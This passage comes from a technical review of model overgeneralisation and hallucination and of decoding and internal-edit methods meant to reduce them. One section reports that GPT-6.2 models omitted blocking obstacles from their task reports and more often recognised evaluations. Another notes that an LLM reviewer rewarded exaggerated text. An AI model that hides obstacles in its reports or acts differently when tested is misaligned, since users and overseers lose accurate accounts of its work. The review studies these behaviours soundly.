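Comparing the last two columns helps to distinguish bias from carelessness. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89% of the narrow conclusions and narrowed only 10% of the broad ones, so its changes strongly favoured generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% and narrowed 15%, which is much closer to what random slips would produce. These comparisons are rough because there were only 20 broad conclusions, but they suggest that a model can summarise without a strong bias towards generality.

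Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. That conclusion is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of generalised conclusions from 20 to 40 (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5 reached 41 (p = 0.047), so the two models performed almost identically but fell on opposite sides of the usual 5% cut-off for significance.

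Experts had also summarised the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the original articles. However, the experts were writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have overgeneralised more.

The study uses the source as its standard and doesn't assess whether a broader conclusion would be justified. It also counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralization, which some readers would consider harmless. None of the models it tested is current. Still, turning a result in one group of patients into a general claim about a treatment could affect what a doctor prescribes.

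Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Asking models to work step by step had no significant effect. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%, which suggests that some of the broad wording came from randomly sampling less probable words.

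### Whether people and models reward assured text

Most of the newer models overgeneralised more than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference tuning may be responsible, because human raters might mark down answers that hedge or give many qualifications. They cite studies in which training on human feedback made models express unwarranted confidence or hedge less, but they did not measure raters' preferences.

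They also point to ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview and overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. This is weak support for their explanation, because a research preview may already have had plenty of preference tuning.

Even a slight preference among raters could have a large effect. Developers often train a reward model, which predicts the raters' choices by giving each response a score r. A common formula for the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

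P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose raters choose an assured version over a careful one 55% of the time. The difference in scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If training includes a KL penalty with weight β and reaches the best possible result, it multiplies the odds of the assured version by

e^(0.20/β)

With β at 0.05, that factor is about 55, so a model that began by writing the assured version 10% of the time would end up writing it about 86% of the time. The 86% is only an illustration, because real training usually stops short of that. But it shows why a preference that is hard to notice in individual comparisons could still change a model substantially.

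Language models that grade text can have the same weakness. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) tested an automated reviewer on a paper with and without exaggerated, unsupported praise in its key sections. Over five evaluations of each version, the reviewer gave higher scores to the exaggerated one. The exaggeration was obvious and the test was small, so it is weak evidence about subtler wording or human raters. If developers used such a reviewer to reward a model, the model could get higher rewards by exaggerating than by improving its evidence.

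### Overstatements that models can recognise

Models can overreach even when they can correctly identify what has not been studied. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The models often made open questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had established.

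All six leading systems in the study had a gap of 30 to 90 percentage points between judgement and reporting. Across 22 models that received identical papers, the more capable ones tended to judge the questions more accurately, but their reports did not improve as much, so their gaps were larger.

The models did much better when a question had been studied. Given the papers that answered it, they reported this correctly in 88–100% of their ordinary answers. Their errors therefore mostly made the existing research look more complete than it was.

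This pattern fits a learned preference for confident answers. It also fits the Chekhov's gun argument, since a model that assumes each paper is there for a reason may stretch a loosely related one to cover the question. We can't tell from these results which explanation is right. But when Zyskind asked the models to check the full texts separately, they recognised most of the overstatements, which is evidence against the idea that they overstate the research only because they can't tell what the papers established.

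### Coherent explanations with the wrong cause

The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. In the paper's terms, an explanation is coherent if its steps are consistent with one another, and grounded if the cause it gives matches the measurable changes.

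A model can't ground an explanation if the measurements don't reveal enough about the cause. He expresses the missing information as

Gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the causes and I(O; C) is how much of that uncertainty the observations remove. Suppose four explanations for the Mill Bridge crack are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If a new test ruled out two of them, it would supply 1 bit, leaving a gap of 0.5. An account that then named a single cause would have to make up the other bit.

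Chacón Sartori compared two technical tasks: choosing settings for a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, and choosing settings for training a machine-learning model. In the compiler task, much of what determines the result is hidden from the model, and its choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than its explanations were grounded. In the training task, the causes are easier to infer from the measurements, and the model's explanations were grounded 30 percentage points more often than its choices succeeded.

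The explanations remained coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have used coherence to tell which were right. Whether the compiler settings worked was no better a guide, because they often worked for reasons other than the ones the model gave.

The 61-point difference between the tasks has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 33 to 91. The tasks also differ in more than how much the model can observe, and Chacón Sartori does not claim that observability caused the reversal. He argues that training favours lovely explanations over likely ones, but the comparison did not vary training, so it can't establish his argument.

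### Obstacles missing from an agent's report

When an agent reports its own work, the user may have no other record of what happened. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

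The term "blocker deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) suggests an intention to mislead, which an omission alone can't prove. The model might instead be following a pattern in its training examples. If most examples of a helpful assistant end with the task complete, a report that mentions no problem is a likely continuation even when a file is missing. This explanation is plausible but untested. It also predicts a different error, in which the model makes up the file's contents and carries on.

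OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The request for accuracy had the opposite effect on most of the summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. This may be because a model can follow a request to list obstacles more easily than a general request to avoid inaccuracies, but neither source compared the two. Developers therefore need to test the exact wording they plan to use. The added instructions also don't help people who run the model without them.

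The tests may understate how often models omit obstacles in real work, since a model could report obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

### Checking each claim and making it less specific

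Zyskind's method uses what the models already recognise by taking a model's judgement about whether anyone has studied the question, checking each cited paper separately, and putting the results into a fixed answer format instead of letting the model write freely. With this method, the rate at which GPT-6-Astra clearly reported that a question was unstudied rose from 8% to 95%, and all six leading systems improved. The method requires extra checks, and the fixed format leaves less room to explain how the papers relate to one another.

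A more general approach splits a report into claims and scores how well the evidence supports each one. A program can then delete the poorly supported ones or replace them with less specific claims. If the documents show only that Mill Bridge opened in the 1970s, the report can give the decade instead of guessing the year.

Making a claim vaguer loses more information the more possibilities it leaves open. If every year of a century is equally likely, naming the right year supplies log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and naming the right decade supplies about 3.3 bits. Naming only the century supplies none, although it is certain to be correct. A system that scores claims only by how well they are supported will rank the century highest, so it also needs to reward informative claims.

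Conformal factuality is a way to choose how strict the deletion rule should be. Suppose people have checked every claim in 99 earlier reports, and a scoring program has given each claim a support score. The method then works as follows:

1. For each report, find the highest score that the program gave to an unsupported claim.
2. Sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the 90th score as the cut-off.
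4. In a new report, keep only the claims that score above it.

If the new report comes from the same kind of source as the earlier ones, it has at least a 90% chance of containing no unsupported claims after the deletions. In general, for n earlier reports and a permitted failure rate of α, the rule is to take the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The guarantee holds even if the scoring program is poor, but the report may then lose most of its content, since even an empty report satisfies the guarantee. Long reports are especially likely to need deletions. If a report has 20 independent claims and each has a 97% chance of being supported, the chance that all are supported is only 54%. Raising that to 90% without deleting anything would require a 99.5% chance for each claim. The guarantee is also an average over reports, so it may fail more often for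 an unusual subject.

Deleting claims can make narrative overreach worse. If the scoring program wrongly gives a low score to the sentence about the laboratory's inconclusive result, the method will delete it, and the Mill Bridge report will again suggest that the flood cracked the girder.

A better check would also cover claims that the report implies. One way to do this could be to compare what a reader would conclude about the cause with what the documents support. The check would also need to search the documents for important results that the report omits, such as the laboratory's finding or an agent's failed tests. These extra checks depend on judgements about what readers would conclude and which results are important, so a guarantee about the written claims does not extend to them.

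Rewriting an unsupported causal claim is often safer than deleting it. "The flood cracked the girder" could become "The inspector found the crack after the flood, but its cause is unknown." The new sentence is less specific about the cause, but it keeps the sequence of events and adds the uncertainty the reader needs to interpret it.

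## Decoding rules and internal edits that weigh evidence against fluency

The checks in the last section apply to text that a model has already written. Developers can also intervene while the model chooses each word, without retraining it, by changing the decoding rule or the signals inside the network. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on such methods and their foundations. Of these, 23 mainly adjust the scores of possible next words, and 48 concern the model's internal states.

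### Contrasting two predictions

A word can be probable because the evidence supports it or because it makes a familiar sentence. In a report about Mill Bridge, "flood" may score well just because articles often blame floods for closing bridges. Contrastive decoding tries to separate the two by comparing two predictions for the same position. Huang writes the score of a word w as

s(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w)

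where p₊ is the preferred prediction, p₋ is the reference, and a and b are weights. If both weights are 1, a word that is equally probable in both predictions scores zero.

The score alone can select nonsense. Suppose a sensible word has a probability of 0.5 in the preferred prediction and 0.25 in the reference, a ratio of 2. A nonsense word with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 has a ratio of 1,000, so the score favors it. Many methods therefore consider only words that have at least, say, a tenth of the top word's probability in the preferred prediction. Here the cut-off would be 0.05, which excludes the nonsense word. The cut-off also keeps the rule from rejecting an obvious word. If both predictions give "of" a probability of 0.95, its ratio is only 1, but no other word can reach the cut-off of 0.095, so the rule still picks "of".

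Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the method to improve the quality of long texts. Their preferred prediction came from a model with 13 billion parameters and their reference from one with 125 million. Methods aimed at hallucination mostly use other references:

- Context-aware decoding uses the same model without the source passage.
- DoLa uses an earlier layer of the same model.
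- DeCoRe weakens the model on purpose by masking the parts that retrieve information from earlier text.

Weakening a model may remove ordinary language skills as well as access to the evidence. Contrasting the original model's scores with the weakened model's then favors outputs that depend on whatever was lost, which may have little to do with facts.

### Following the passage, right or wrong

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, developed context-aware decoding because models often ignore what they have just read. LLaMA, given a document listing Argentina's three World Cup wins, still answered "Two". Their rule makes the probability of a word proportional to

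p(w | passage)^(1+α) / p(w | no passage)^α

With α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. They used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the passage contradicts the model's memory.

Suppose a model is about to name the reason for the Mill Bridge closure. With the documents, it gives "crack" a probability of 0.30 and the more familiar "flood" 0.40. Without them, it gives "crack" 0.05 and "flood" 0.60. Greedy decoding prints "flood". At α = 1 the scores are

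crack: 0.30² / 0.05 = 1.8

flood: 0.40² / 0.60 ≈ 0.27

so "crack" wins by nearly seven to one. Any α above about 0.13 would be enough to reverse the choice.

Context-aware decoding applies the same arithmetic when the passage is wrong. Suppose the leaflet misprints the bridge's opening year as 1947 instead of 1974. The model gives 1947 a probability of 0.30 with the leaflet and 0.05 without it, and gives 1974 a probability of 0.40 with the leaflet and 0.60 without it. Greedy decoding with the leaflet prints 1974, the true year. Context-aware decoding prints 1947, which makes the report more faithful to the leaflet but less accurate.

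Some tests of context-aware decoding reward a model for following a document that is wrong. NQ-Swap replaces the correct name in a document with a random one and counts the random name as the right answer. Context-aware decoding raised the NQ-Swap score of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 9.6% to 37.7%. The same model's improvement on the unaltered questions, from 23.8% to 34.0%, is better evidence that the method helps with true answers.

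Jiang, Wu and colleagues did not find such gains with newer models in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026). They first tested which facts each model could already recall, then supplied a right or wrong passage. The table shows the percentage of exact-match answers under greedy decoding, context-aware decoding and their own adaptive rule, in that order.

| Model | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong | Both right |
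|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 / 21.8 / 75.0 | 4.5 / 0.8 / 33.3 | 64.8 / 21.3 / 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 / 70.5 / 88.0 | 5.3 / 0.3 / 22.5 | 82.8 / 25.0 / 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 / 25.8 / 85.8 | 1.0 / 0.3 / 15.8 | 86.0 / 36.3 / 88.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 / 66.0 / 84.3 | 1.8 / 0.5 / 17.0 | 93.8 / 72.5 / 93.8 |

When the passage was wrong, greedy decoding gave the right answer at most 5% of the time, so the contrast could not lower accuracy much further. All four models answered "Lyon" with both decoding rules when a passage named it as the capital of France.

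The losses with correct passages are more surprising, and they are partly due to the form of the answers. Llama3-8B often gave the correct name and then kept copying the passage, while Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon and wrote "Alexander" instead of "Alexander Fleming". Exact matching marks both as wrong. Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or scraps of web pages. A limit on candidate tokens is meant to block such output, but the formula for context-aware decoding doesn't include one.

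The adaptive rule compares the model's highest probability with and without the passage at each token. If the passage raises that probability, the rule amplifies the passage's effect. Otherwise it moves the prediction back towards the one the model makes without the passage. When the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong, the rule recovered some correct answers, though at least two-thirds of the answers were still wrong. Averaged over five test sets, the rule beat greedy decoding by five points with Llama3-8B and was within 0.3 points of it with the other three models.

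Confidence is also a poor guide to which source is right. In both Mill Bridge examples, the model's highest probability is 0.60 without the documents and 0.40 with them, so the adaptive rule moves towards memory. It keeps the true year, 1974, but also keeps the wrong answer, "flood". The two cases have the same four probabilities, so no rule that uses only those numbers can get both right. A rule would also need information about the source, such as its date or author.

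Intervening only at some words goes back at least to van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister's *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022). They found that summarisation models were more uncertain at the first word of a hallucination than at faithful words. Their rule normally picks words by log p(w | article). When the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, the rule subtracts λ log p(w), where p(w) comes from a language model that hasn't seen the article and λ sets how much is subtracted. For one of their two models, one automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.155 to 0.167, but another fell from 0.221 to 0.193. They trusted the one that rose because its developers had trained it on the same kind of news summary. Nobody checked the new summaries by hand, so the result is inconclusive.

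This kind of contrast would not prevent narrative overreach even if the passage were perfect. The misleading Mill Bridge report mentions the high river, the crack and the closure, which all come from the documents. All three would be less probable without the documents, so the rule would promote them, along with the false impression that the flood cracked the girder.

### Contrasting layers

DoLa needs no passage. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one is used to predict the next word. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, apply the same final step to earlier layers to see how the prediction develops. In their example, the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is probable at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes more probable in the later ones. At each token, DoLa finds the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one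 and scores each plausible word by

log [p_final(w) / p_early(w)]

This favours "Olympia". The method assumes that late changes reflect factual knowledge, but Huang points out that they can also reflect an increasingly confident mistake.

The original experiments tested DoLa on four LLaMA models using TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. In free generation, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. The 33-billion-parameter model gained the most, rising from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share of its answers that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Its score improved because it declined 8% of questions instead of 38%. Contrasting it with a small model instead raised the share of true answers to 81.5%, but it declined 63% of questions. For the other three models, DoLa did increase the share of true answers.

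Much of the later evidence comes from multiple-choice scoring, in which researchers compare the model's scores for fixed answers instead of having it write its own. For the 65-billion-parameter model, DoLa raised the share of probability on true answers from 46.9% to 64.6%, but the share of questions on which the model ranked the best answer first rose only from 30.8% to 31.1%. Words below the plausibility cut-off get a score of −1,000, so a single unusual word can decide between two answers.

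*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) chooses the early layer based on which previous words each layer draws on. With the smallest LLaMA model, the paper's best variant put 62.8% of the probability on true answers, against 56.5% for DoLa. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 56.4% and 56.3%. Both of the paper's benchmarks use multiple-choice scoring, so these results don't show whether the models would write fewer falsehoods.

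Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, assume nearly the opposite, that some late layers cause hallucinations. When a layer reverses the direction in which the prediction was moving, their method, DeLask, blends that layer's output with the previous layer's. On LLaMA3-8B, DoLa did worse than ordinary decoding on all nine of their measures. DeLask did better on all nine, but its gains on the three free-generation tasks were only 0.5 to 1.0 points. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, DeLask scored 41.7% against 39.7% for ordinary decoding, but this was the best of nine settings they tried on the same test. The other eight scored between 39.9% and 41.1%.

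*Look Before You Leap* (2026) has the broadest recent comparison in free generation. Ryu, Yun and colleagues tested DoLa, three successors, SLED (2024), END (2025) and ActLCD (2025), and their own method, DESCAPE. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, and the percentage of claims in model-written biographies that a reference source supported.

| Decoding | TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | Biographies, Llama-3.1-8B | Biographies, Mistral-7B | Biographies, Qwen2.5-7B |
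|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.4 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 47.1 | 47.0 | 40.7 |
| DoLa | 39.3 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 28.6 |
| SLED | 42.5 | 43.3 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 45.0 | 39.1 |
| END | 44.9 | 43.1 | 42.1 | 37.2 | 21.6 | 38.3 |
| ActLCD | 45.1 | 43.1 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 40.9 |
| DESCAPE | 48.5 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 67.2 | 47.9 | 40.8 |

DoLa did worse than greedy decoding in four of the six columns. It also lowered strict accuracy for all three models on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. Llama's strict accuracy fell from 30.0% to 16.8%. END improved every TruthfulQA score but lowered every biography score, so tests on short answers alone would have missed the decline.

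Ryu and colleagues weakened a model by switching off part of the processing in a band of layers, then measured how far each word's probability fell. The probabilities of factual words fell more than those of words such as "the", but hallucinated words were more likely to show extreme falls. Their method, DESCAPE, therefore rewards a moderate fall and penalises a very large one, whereas ordinary contrastive decoding would reward the very large fall most. DESCAPE uses a small trained network to estimate the fall.

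DESCAPE beat greedy decoding in all six columns, but its one large gain, on biographies, appeared with only one model. On TruthfulQA, Llama's answers became more informative but were true slightly less often. The gains from layer contrast therefore mostly don't carry over from multiple choice to free generation, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. None of these papers tested a leading commercial model, and outsiders usually can't test one because the methods need access to the model's layers.

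### An option to abstain

A contrast between two predictions chooses the better-supported word, even when neither prediction has any support. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, add a third prediction, from a prompt that tells the model to abstain if it lacks the information. Their method, contrastive decoding with abstention (CDA), adds up the three sets of word scores:

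z = w_m z_memory + w_p z_passage + (1 − w_m − w_p) z_abstain

The weights depend on how much surer the model is with the real question than with a blank placeholder. Let r_m be the share of uncertainty that the question removes when the model relies on memory, and r_p the share it removes when the model also has the passage. Then w_m = r_m²/(r_m + r_p), and w_p = r_p²/(r_m + r_p). If r_p is 0.9 and r_m is 0.1, the passage gets a weight of 0.81 and abstention gets 0.18. If both are 0.1, abstention gets 0.90.

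A quarter of the test questions were unanswerable, because the model didn't know the fact and the passage was irrelevant. The table gives the percentages of correct, declined and wrong answers for Llama3-8B. Adaptive contrast blends the model's memory with the passage but has no option to abstain.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with passage | 50.0 / 0.3 / 49.8 | 49.9 / 0.2 / 49.9 |
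| Prompt that asks for abstention | 38.4 / 18.9 / 42.7 | 45.2 / 18.3 / 36.5 |
| Adaptive contrast | 62.4 / 0.1 / 37.5 | 65.0 / 0.1 / 34.9 |
| CDA | 52.3 / 15.2 / 32.5 | 58.4 / 16.2 / 25.5 |

CDA clearly beat a prompt that asked the model to abstain. Whether it beat the adaptive contrast depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On Natural Questions, it removed 5 points of wrong answers but lost 10 points of correct ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about twice the reward for a correct one. On HotpotQA, the break-even penalty is about 0.7 times the reward. Kim and colleagues assumed that every passage was factual, and their method uses roughly twice as much computation as greedy decoding.

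A contrast can also make a model answer when it would otherwise have abstained. *Lost in Contrast (2026)* reports this for models that answer questions about pictures, where the reference often comes from a blurred or missing picture. Suppose the prompt allows "unknown" as an answer. With the clear picture, the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.5 and "red" 0.3. With the blurred one, it gives "unknown" 0.8 and "red" 0.1, since there is less to see. Squaring the first probability and dividing by the second, as before, gives a score of 0.31 for "unknown" and 0.9 for "red", so the model guesses "red". Context-aware decoding could do the same with text, because a model without the passage should be more likely to abstain.

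### Strengthening an internal signal to abstain

Some methods change the model's internal signals instead of its final probabilities, which can damage other abilities. Inference-time intervention, for example, shifts those signals in selected parts of the network in a direction associated with truthful answers. Huang reports that it raised a LLaMA model's share of true and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%, but also raised its log loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41.

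Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters for the parts that determine whether a model answers or abstains. Just before the model wrote its first word, they took the score of the most likely word that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely word that would begin an abstention. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

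On unanswerable questions, the difference was positive 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. In every model, though, the difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. The models therefore had some information about which questions they couldn't answer, but often answered anyway.

To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They kept the components whose gates stayed open under pressure to close, or stayed closed under pressure to open. These made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention tended to be in later layers and were often too weak to reverse the model's tendency to answer.

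Multiplying the output of the abstention components by up to 3 reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from 29.6% to 19.7%. But it raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. The edit made the models abstain more often without making them much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Stronger amplification didn't finish the job. Between factors of 100 and 1,000, the rate of wrongly attempted answers hardly changed and stayed well above zero. The cause is a step that rescales the signal to a standard size before each layer's main calculations. If R is everything the model has computed so far and h is the amplified component, then for a large factor α

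normalise(R + αh) ≈ normalise(h)

so α drops out. By then the component has also drowned out R, which holds what the model has worked out about the question. The same treatment of the answering components pushed needless abstentions almost to zero at a factor of 10, so the two groups are not equal opponents.

Removing the answering components mostly made the models answer more, and it destroyed much of the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions. The components are therefore not simple switches, since removing a switch for answering should have made the models abstain more.

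Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide from the components' activity whether the model should answer. Averaged over the ten models, the share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. The gain was still about 7 points on two sets of questions that the network had not trained on. All of the unanswerable questions lacked either a definite answer or the information needed to work one out. The study didn't test whether the same components respond when an answer exists but the model never learned it, such as an obscure person's birthday.

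## Settling on an answer at a single word

A model can give the right answer a higher total probability than any other and still output a wrong one, because decoding usually picks one token at a time and the right answer's probability may be split among several possible first tokens. Once the first token is chosen, the rest of the reply has to fit it. This is premature commitment at the scale of a single token, since decoding makes the choice without first comparing complete answers.

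### One answer, several first words

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer is St. Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and each of these can begin an accepted name for the cathedral. With rarer forms included, the first tokens of the right answer totalled 0.501, while "Mos", the start of "Moscow", had 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, so it chose "Mos".

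To find such cases, they add up the probabilities of every token that can begin the answer:

P_mass(t; c) = Σ P(v | Q, y₁ … y_t₋₁), summed over all v in S_c

Here Q is the question, the y's are the tokens already written, and S_c is the set of first tokens for answer c. Each set comes from the accepted names in the question's answer key, usually 5 to 20 of them, with variants for capital letters and spaces.

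The sum matters at the commitment step, where the model writes the first token of its answer. When an instruction-tuned model answers a short question, this is normally the first token of the reply. Base models, which have only been pretrained, often start with a blank line and commit later.

### How often it happens

Yeom and colleagues gave 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, using greedy decoding. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass for the right answer was at least 0.2 at the commitment step. Between 16% and 47% of wrong answers were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size. The table shows six of the nine models and splits the failures by whether the model's first token could have begun the right answer.

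| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token wrong | First token right, rest wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 | 539 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

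The cut-off of 0.2 is arbitrary, but the rise with size also appears at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4.

Part of the rise may be because larger models have learned more. From the smallest Llama to the largest, the number of wrong answers with little probability on the right one fell from 2,158 to 879. A model that generally puts more probability on right answers will also have more errors where the right answer's probability is above 0.2.

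### What instruction tuning changes

Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to instruction tuning, based on cases where the first token was wrong. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 at the smallest size to 0.57 at the largest, and in the instruction-tuned Llama models from 0.33 to 0.49. In base models it stayed between about 0.26 and 0.33 at every size. The paper finds that large instruction-tuned models also put more probability on the first token when it is right.

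But base models also fail this way, without instruction tuning. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 40% in the base version and 47% in the tuned version. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was 42% and 41%. The rate also rose with size among the Llama base models, from 18% at 1 billion parameters. The smaller Qwen base models had rates as low as 0.4%, but they got only 1–3% of questions right and often opened with blank lines, so their first token is weak evidence of what they had learned.

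The difference between the base and tuned models depends on the cut-off. At 0.4, the rates for the two largest base models drop to 20% and 27%, while the tuned versions stay at 37% and 36%. At 0.1, the base models have the higher rates. The base models therefore often leave a moderate amount of probability on the right answer's first tokens, while the tuned ones more often leave a large amount. The comparison can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of any preference tuning the same models received afterwards.

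### Whether the model had the answer

P_mass covers only first tokens, so the headline figure doesn't show that the model knew the answer in up to 47% of its errors. In about 80% of the failures, the model's first token matched the right answer but the rest of the reply didn't. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer is Adam Smith and the model replies "Adam Levine". A probability of 0.5 on "Adam" includes everyone called Adam, so it could come entirely from Levine.

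Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this, and split these cases by the second token. In the largest tuned models, about four-fifths of the replies also matched the right answer's second token. That seems more like knowledge, but the paper's examples are odd. They include "George Washington Carver" for George Washington and "New York Times" for New York. Both replies would pass if any reply containing an accepted name counts as correct, as is usual with this kind of scoring. If so, the real cases must look different, and some could be correct answers in a form that the answer key lacks.

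In the cleaner cases, the first token was wrong despite a P_mass of at least 0.2. These cases make up 3–10% of all wrong answers. Even here P_mass can be too high, since "C" begins many names besides a cathedral's.

These cases also mostly differ from the St. Basil's example. For Qwen3.5-9B, Yeom and colleagues compared them with correct answers that also had a P_mass of at least 0.2. The most probable right token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. In the main text, they interpret this as a sign that the failures spread their probability over several forms. An appendix gives a simpler reason, which is that the failures had much less total probability on the right answer (about 0.26, compared with 0.79 for the correct answers). In a typical failure, a single form held about 98% of that total.

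In the largest tuned models, the wrong token was usually more probable than all the right ones combined, typically by a factor of 1.45 in Llama-3.1-70B and 1.65 in Qwen2.5-72B. In those cases, adding up the probabilities of the right answer's different names would not correct the error. Grouping equivalent tokens among the 50 most probable and choosing the best group corrected 2.4% of the wrong first tokens in the tuned Llama, or about 4 of 170, and 1.8% in the tuned Qwen. It corrected 6–7% in the base versions. Split probability is a fault of greedy decoding, but it is a minor cause of false answers in these models.

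It's also unclear whether any of this applies to full sentences. The researchers had Qwen3.5-9B answer in complete sentences and aligned 500 replies at the word that gave the answer. According to the main text, wrong replies had an average P_mass of 0.77 for the right answer at that word, but according to an appendix, they had almost no P_mass for it at any point. These can't both be right, so we can't tell from them whether the model had the right answer when it gave a wrong one.

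P_mass can't serve as a warning either, because computing it requires the right answer.

### Raising a whole answer's probability to a power

Another approach compares complete texts using only the model's own probabilities. Looking for the single most probable text is the obvious way to do it, but that often makes the output worse and repetitive. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead sample from what they call the power distribution. If p(x) is the probability of a complete text x, the new probability is

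π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where the sum runs over all possible texts and α is greater than 1. Probable texts gain and improbable ones lose, an effect known as sharpening. With α = 2, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable.

Sampling at a low temperature of 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time and rescales them after each step, without regard to what comes next.

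Suppose a reply can begin with word *a*, at a probability of 0.4, or word *b*, at 0.6. After *a* there is only one way to finish. After *b* there are four, all equally likely, so each complete text has a probability of 0.15. With α = 2, the chance of starting with *a* is

low temperature: 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 31%

whole texts: 0.4² / (0.4² + 4 × 0.15²) = 0.16 / 0.25 = 64%

Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of a word's possible completions and then raises the total to the power α, while power sampling raises each probability to that power before adding. The difference between the two methods grows as α increases. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling picks *a* 16% of the time and power sampling picks it 93% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks *b*.

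Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where a word can look promising but lead only to weak continuations. If the four completions of *b* are different answers, *a* should win because it leads to the most probable one. If they are four wordings of the same answer, that answer had a probability of 0.6 and should have won. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) makes this point about reasoning, where several lines of argument may reach the same result. Power sampling weighs each line separately, when their probabilities should be added together.

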